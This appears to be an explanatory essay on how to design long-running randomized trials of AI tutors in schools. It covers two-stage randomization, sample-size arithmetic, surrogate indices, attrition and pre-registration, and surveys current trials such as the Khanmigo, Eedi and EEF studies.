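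Much of the dispute depends on that last claim, which a long trial could test. Researchers would give every student the same AI and set tasks that it often gets wrong. If students randomly assigned to the tutor had gained more unassisted skill and also did better work with the AI, the two goals would largely coincide. If they had gained the skill but did no better with the AI, the case for exams without AI would be weaker, at least for that skill. Until such a trial has been run, the unassisted test should remain the main outcome for schoolchildren, because they need the skill for next year's lessons and nobody knows what AI they will have at 30.

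Longer trials should separately test how well students judge AI output, because students can trust AI less without judging it better. Islam and colleagues found that undergraduates who had to answer a question before consulting an AI rated it as less credible, which is an improvement only if the AI is often wrong. Suppose a test shows students 20 solutions, 10 of them wrong, and scores them by subtracting the number of correct solutions they reject from the number of errors they catch. A student who rejects all 20 scores 10 − 10 = 0, the same as a student who accepts everything.

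### Who keeps the tutor in the second year?

Suppose students use an AI tutor for a year, and their lead over the comparison students halves in the year after the trial ends. The comparison students may have caught up, as they do after most programmes. Or the tutored students may have learned more slowly because they had come to rely on a tool they no longer had. Researchers can't separate these two explanations with an ordinary follow-up, because every tutored student loses the tutor at the same time.

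A second random assignment can. In the first year, chance decides who gets the tutor. When the second year begins, chance decides which of those students keep it and which lose it, while the comparison group continues without it. Everyone takes the same tests without AI. The last column uses the earlier example, in which the tutor adds 0.10 SD each year and half of the existing lead disappears:

| Comparison | What it answers | Example |
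|---|---|---|
| Tutor and no tutor, end of year 1 | What does a year with the tutor add? | 0.10 SD |
| Lost it and never had it, end of year 2 | How much of the gain is left a year after the tutor goes? | 0.05 SD |
| Kept it and lost it, end of year 2 | What does a second year add? | 0.10 SD |
| Kept it and never had it, end of year 2 | What do two years add in total? | 0.15 SD |

Researchers should report test scores on first-year and second-year topics separately. If the lead on first-year topics shrinks equally among students who kept the tutor and students who lost it, withdrawal is not the cause. If it shrinks only among those who lost the tutor, continued use was preserving the gain.

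The most revealing comparison on second-year topics is between students who had the tutor only in the first year and students who never had it, since both groups study those topics without it. If the students who had the tutor do better, what they learned in the first year is helping them learn new material. If they do worse, a year with the tutor has left them less able to learn without it. No AI tutoring trial has yet been able to test for this dependence over a whole school year.

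The second draw should include everyone originally assigned the tutor, even students who never opened it, because researchers can't tell which students in the comparison group would have used it. Schools shouldn't learn who will lose the tutor until the second year begins, or students may use it differently in the first year. Parents may object to losing a tool their children like, but a lottery is easier to defend if the school can pay for only half as many licences in the second year.

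The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee came close to this design by accident. The researchers randomized grades, and students moved up a grade the next year, so some had the tutor in both years, some in one and some in neither. But whether students stayed in the remedial programme depended partly on their scores, and the groups were small. In their analysis plan, Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*) calculated that the test of persistence could reliably detect only effects of 0.18 SD or more. The first-year effect turned out to be 0.02 SD.

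### How many students?

When researchers split N students into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between them is 2/√N standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true effect d must be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 reach the threshold for significance and 0.84 allow for bad luck. Setting d = 2.8 × 2/√N gives

N = 31 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the average in the 141 large education trials, therefore takes about 8,700 students. If half of it fades within a year, detecting the remaining 0.03 SD takes about 35,000, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

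Adjusting for baseline scores, from a test taken before the programme starts, reduces these numbers. If baseline scores explain half of the variation in later scores, the trial needs half as many students. Randomizing whole classes instead of individual students multiplies the number needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of students in a class and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and a share of 15 percent, the trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many students.

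| True effect | Students randomized individually | The same, with baseline scores | Classes randomized, with baseline scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 3,100 | 1,600 | 7,200 |
| 0.06 SD | 8,700 | 4,400 | 20,000 |
| 0.03 SD | 35,000 | 17,000 | 80,000 |

The two-stage design needs even more students because, with three equal groups, the comparison between students who lost the tutor and students who never had it uses only two-thirds of the sample. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 26,000 students, even with individual randomization and good baseline scores. Attrition before the last test would raise that number, as would the weakening of baseline scores as predictors over the years.

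Randomizing groups instead of individual pupils can greatly reduce a trial's ability to detect small effects. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a registered, year-long British trial of the mathematics platform Eedi with about 15,000 pupils in 28 schools. The trial randomizes 84 year groups, and the smallest effect it can reliably detect is 0.17 to 0.24 SD. If pupils were randomized individually, the same number would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.03 SD. Recruiting more schools would help, but adding pupils to the same year groups would make little difference.

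Such calculations can be too pessimistic. Oreopoulos and Low expected to detect effects as small as 3.8 percentile points on the mathematics test. The standard error in their published results is 0.6 points, which means they could detect effects as small as about 1.7 points. Comparing grades within the same school and adjusting for earlier scores apparently removed more of the variation between grades than they had expected.

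Software makes it easier to randomize individual students, because classmates can use different versions of a platform. Individual randomization works less well if the teacher has to build lessons around the tutor, or if students share its responses with each other.

### Can researchers avoid the wait?

Even a two-year trial ends long before students have jobs. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a forecast of a later outcome. The method needs two sets of data. The trial shows how the tutor changes early outcomes such as test scores. A second set of records, from people who never took part in the trial, shows how the same early outcomes relate to a later one, such as finishing high school. The surrogate index is the later outcome that these records predict for each student:

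index = expected later outcome, given the student's early outcomes and background

estimated long-term effect = average index with the tutor − average index without it

In the simplest version, researchers multiply the effect on each early outcome by its weight in the records and add the results. Suppose each extra SD in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 6 percentage points higher in the records, and each extra SD in reading with one 4 points higher. If a tutor raises mathematics by 0.10 SD and reading by 0.02 SD, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.10 × 6 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.68 percentage points. The Tutor CoPilot researchers used this kind of calculation to convert extra exit tickets into year-end test scores.

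Besides a valid trial, the method requires two strong assumptions. The first, called surrogacy, is that if two students have the same background and the same early outcomes, whether one of them had the tutor makes no difference to the later outcome. An AI tutor would break this assumption if it raised scores but made students quicker to give up when they work alone, or if it drilled the question types on one exam without improving the underlying skill. Athey and colleagues note that using several tests reduces the damage from teaching to the test. Measures of effort and of unassisted work months later would also help.

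The second assumption, comparability, is that early outcomes predict the later outcome equally well in the trial and in the records. This is hard to believe for AI tutoring, because anyone whose adult earnings are on record took school exams before students had chatbots and entered a job market that AI has since begun to change. An algebra score may now predict earnings better or worse than it did then, and we can't tell which from the old records.

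*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how an unmeasured factor, such as ambition, can bias the index by raising both test scores and earnings. The records then make test scores look more valuable than they are, and the index overestimates the long-term effect. An intervention can even improve the early outcome and worsen the later one, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

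The method has worked well in at least one case. Athey and colleagues tested it on a California job-training experiment whose nine-year results they already knew. An index built from the first 18 months of employment data came close to the true long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than that of the direct estimate. *Estimating long term treatment effects* reports tests of the method on nine long trials in developing countries. The method underestimated long-term effects by 0.05 SD on average, possibly because it missed some of the ways the programmes worked. That error is nearly as large as the effect of a typical programme in the large education trials, so researchers can't yet use the method to tell a small lasting benefit from none.

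Athey and colleagues propose a shared library of indices that have matched real long-term results. Filling it will require long trials. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which summarizes a workshop on experiments in the technology industry, concludes that even a few long experiments are very useful for checking surrogates and that nothing can replace such experiments.

### What can go wrong in two years?

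The tutor will change during the trial. Accepting updates is more practical than insisting on one fixed version, which no school would be able to buy by the end. Researchers can give each update to all the tutored students on the same day and record the date. Udeshi and colleagues use language models to rate how well Khanmigo teaches. Researchers could apply one fixed rating method like this to conversations from every version to see when the teaching itself changed.

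*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) suggests using rapid randomized trials to keep up with innovation, and describes teacher-led trials of Medly, an AI tutor for science exams in England. Short trials are good for choosing between versions of a tutor, but they end too early to measure lasting effects. A long trial could include short ones, as long as its comparison group does not take part in them.

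Comparison students will use other AI, and researchers have to decide whether to allow it. The EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes two trials of teachers' lesson planning that used different rules. In the first, teachers with ChatGPT spent 31 percent less time planning than comparison teachers, who were asked not to use any AI. In the second, teachers with Aila spent 24 percent less time than comparison teachers, who could use any other AI. The tools and teachers also differed between the trials, so the rule may not explain the gap. If researchers allow other AI, they need to ask both groups the same questions about their use of it every term.

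In both EEF trials, teachers used the tool less over the ten weeks. If students do the same, a one-term result will overstate what the tutor adds in a normal term, so a long trial should report usage month by month.

Losing even a small share of students can bias a trial's result. Suppose the tutor has no effect, but the tutoring group loses an extra 5 percent of its students, all of them one SD below average. The remaining 95 percent will average 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.05 SD higher, which could be mistaken for a typical programme's effect. In Tennessee, 482 eighth graders left for high school after the first year, and another 190 students left over the two years for other reasons. A trial with a two-year follow-up should therefore start with younger grades, or follow students into high school through state records.

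Message logs can show whether students ask the tutor for explanations or answers. But comparison students have no logs, and tutored students' logs miss whatever they ask other chatbots. The logs can help explain a result, but only a comparison of the randomly assigned groups can show whether the tutor caused it. Children also type personal details, so it is safer to publish message categories or paraphrases, as Oreopoulos and Low did, than the messages themselves.

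Researchers should publish their analysis plan before they see any results. Oreopoulos registered the Khanmigo trial (*AI-Powered Tutoring*, 2024) before the first school year, but the detailed analysis plan dates from May 2026, when four of the five terms of data already existed. Oreopoulos and Low state that they calculated the plan's statistical settings without looking at differences between the groups, but a plan written that late still gives readers less protection than one written at the start.

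A registration should also include predictions. Before a two-stage trial begins, the developer, the researchers and some outsiders could each forecast take-up, the effect after a year and the share of that effect remaining a year later. If half of a 0.10 SD gain then disappeared, readers could check whether anyone had predicted it and learn whose forecasts to trust in later trials.

### Trials under way

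None of the current trials has the full design, but several have parts of it:

| Trial | Size | Last test planned |
|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | 53 grades in 18 schools | State exam, results pending |
| Eedi with Google DeepMind | 1,525 students in 10 schools | End of a 12-week programme |
| Eedi, led from Harvard | About 15,000 pupils in 28 schools | End of the 2026–27 school year |
| EEF, mathematics homework | Up to 51 schools | In class, after a six-week programme |
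| EEF, science revision | Up to 63 schools | One to two weeks after revision |
| EEF, biology | Up to 20 schools | About three weeks after learning |

The second trial by Eedi and Google DeepMind corrects important weaknesses of their first, in which the same student might get a human tutor on one question and the AI on the next. Each student now stays in one group throughout, according to the trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026). Eedi's *Launched* lists four groups, which get different help when students make a mistake: prewritten material and videos, a human tutor, an AI tutor, or an AI tutor that also has information about the individual student. The main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardized test from another company.

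The trial randomizes individual students, so each student provides much more information than in Goel's trial, but it is still too small to detect modest effects reliably. Brazão calculated a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups. If Eedi kept the planned proportions, comparing both AI groups with the prewritten material could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 SD. Human tutors check every AI message, so the results won't show how the AI performs unsupervised.

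Eedi expected results in summer 2026 but had apparently published none by early December. The registration lists no test after the programme ends. Eedi could still add a one-year follow-up cheaply, because the oldest students will take their national exams at 16 in summer 2027. If the researchers have permission, they could link those grades to the original random groups.

Goel's trial lasts a full school year and makes the effect on low-income pupils one of its two main outcomes. It could become a two-stage trial if, in September 2027, a second random draw decided which of the treated year groups kept the AI tutor. But with only 42 treated year groups, the second stage could detect only large differences. Two-year trials in British schools are clearly possible, since Eedi reports that an earlier trial of its platform found a gain of 0.30 SD after 24 months. The p-value of 0.004 implies a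 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.50 SD. Pupils used the platform throughout, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain remains after they stop.

Tennessee students take the state exam every year, so the researchers could keep following them at little cost to study how long Khanmigo's gains last. The pending exam results won't establish that.

The EEF announced its three trials in November 2026 and plans to run them in spring and summer 2027. The homework trial compares Gemini's Guided Learning mode with ordinary homework support. The revision trial compares guided AI, standard AI and no AI, so it can separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of having AI at all. The biology trial will also examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to an AI, which few other trials have measured. All three trials are short, and a repeat test a year later would add a lot of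 evidence about lasting effects for little money.

The British government is preparing to bring AI tutors into schools and has chosen six companies as development partners (Computer Weekly, *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026). Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) quotes researchers who call the evidence "lacking". If the government can't supply every school at once, it could choose by lottery which schools start first. A second lottery a year later could decide which of those schools keep the tutor and which wait, and national exams would measure the results.
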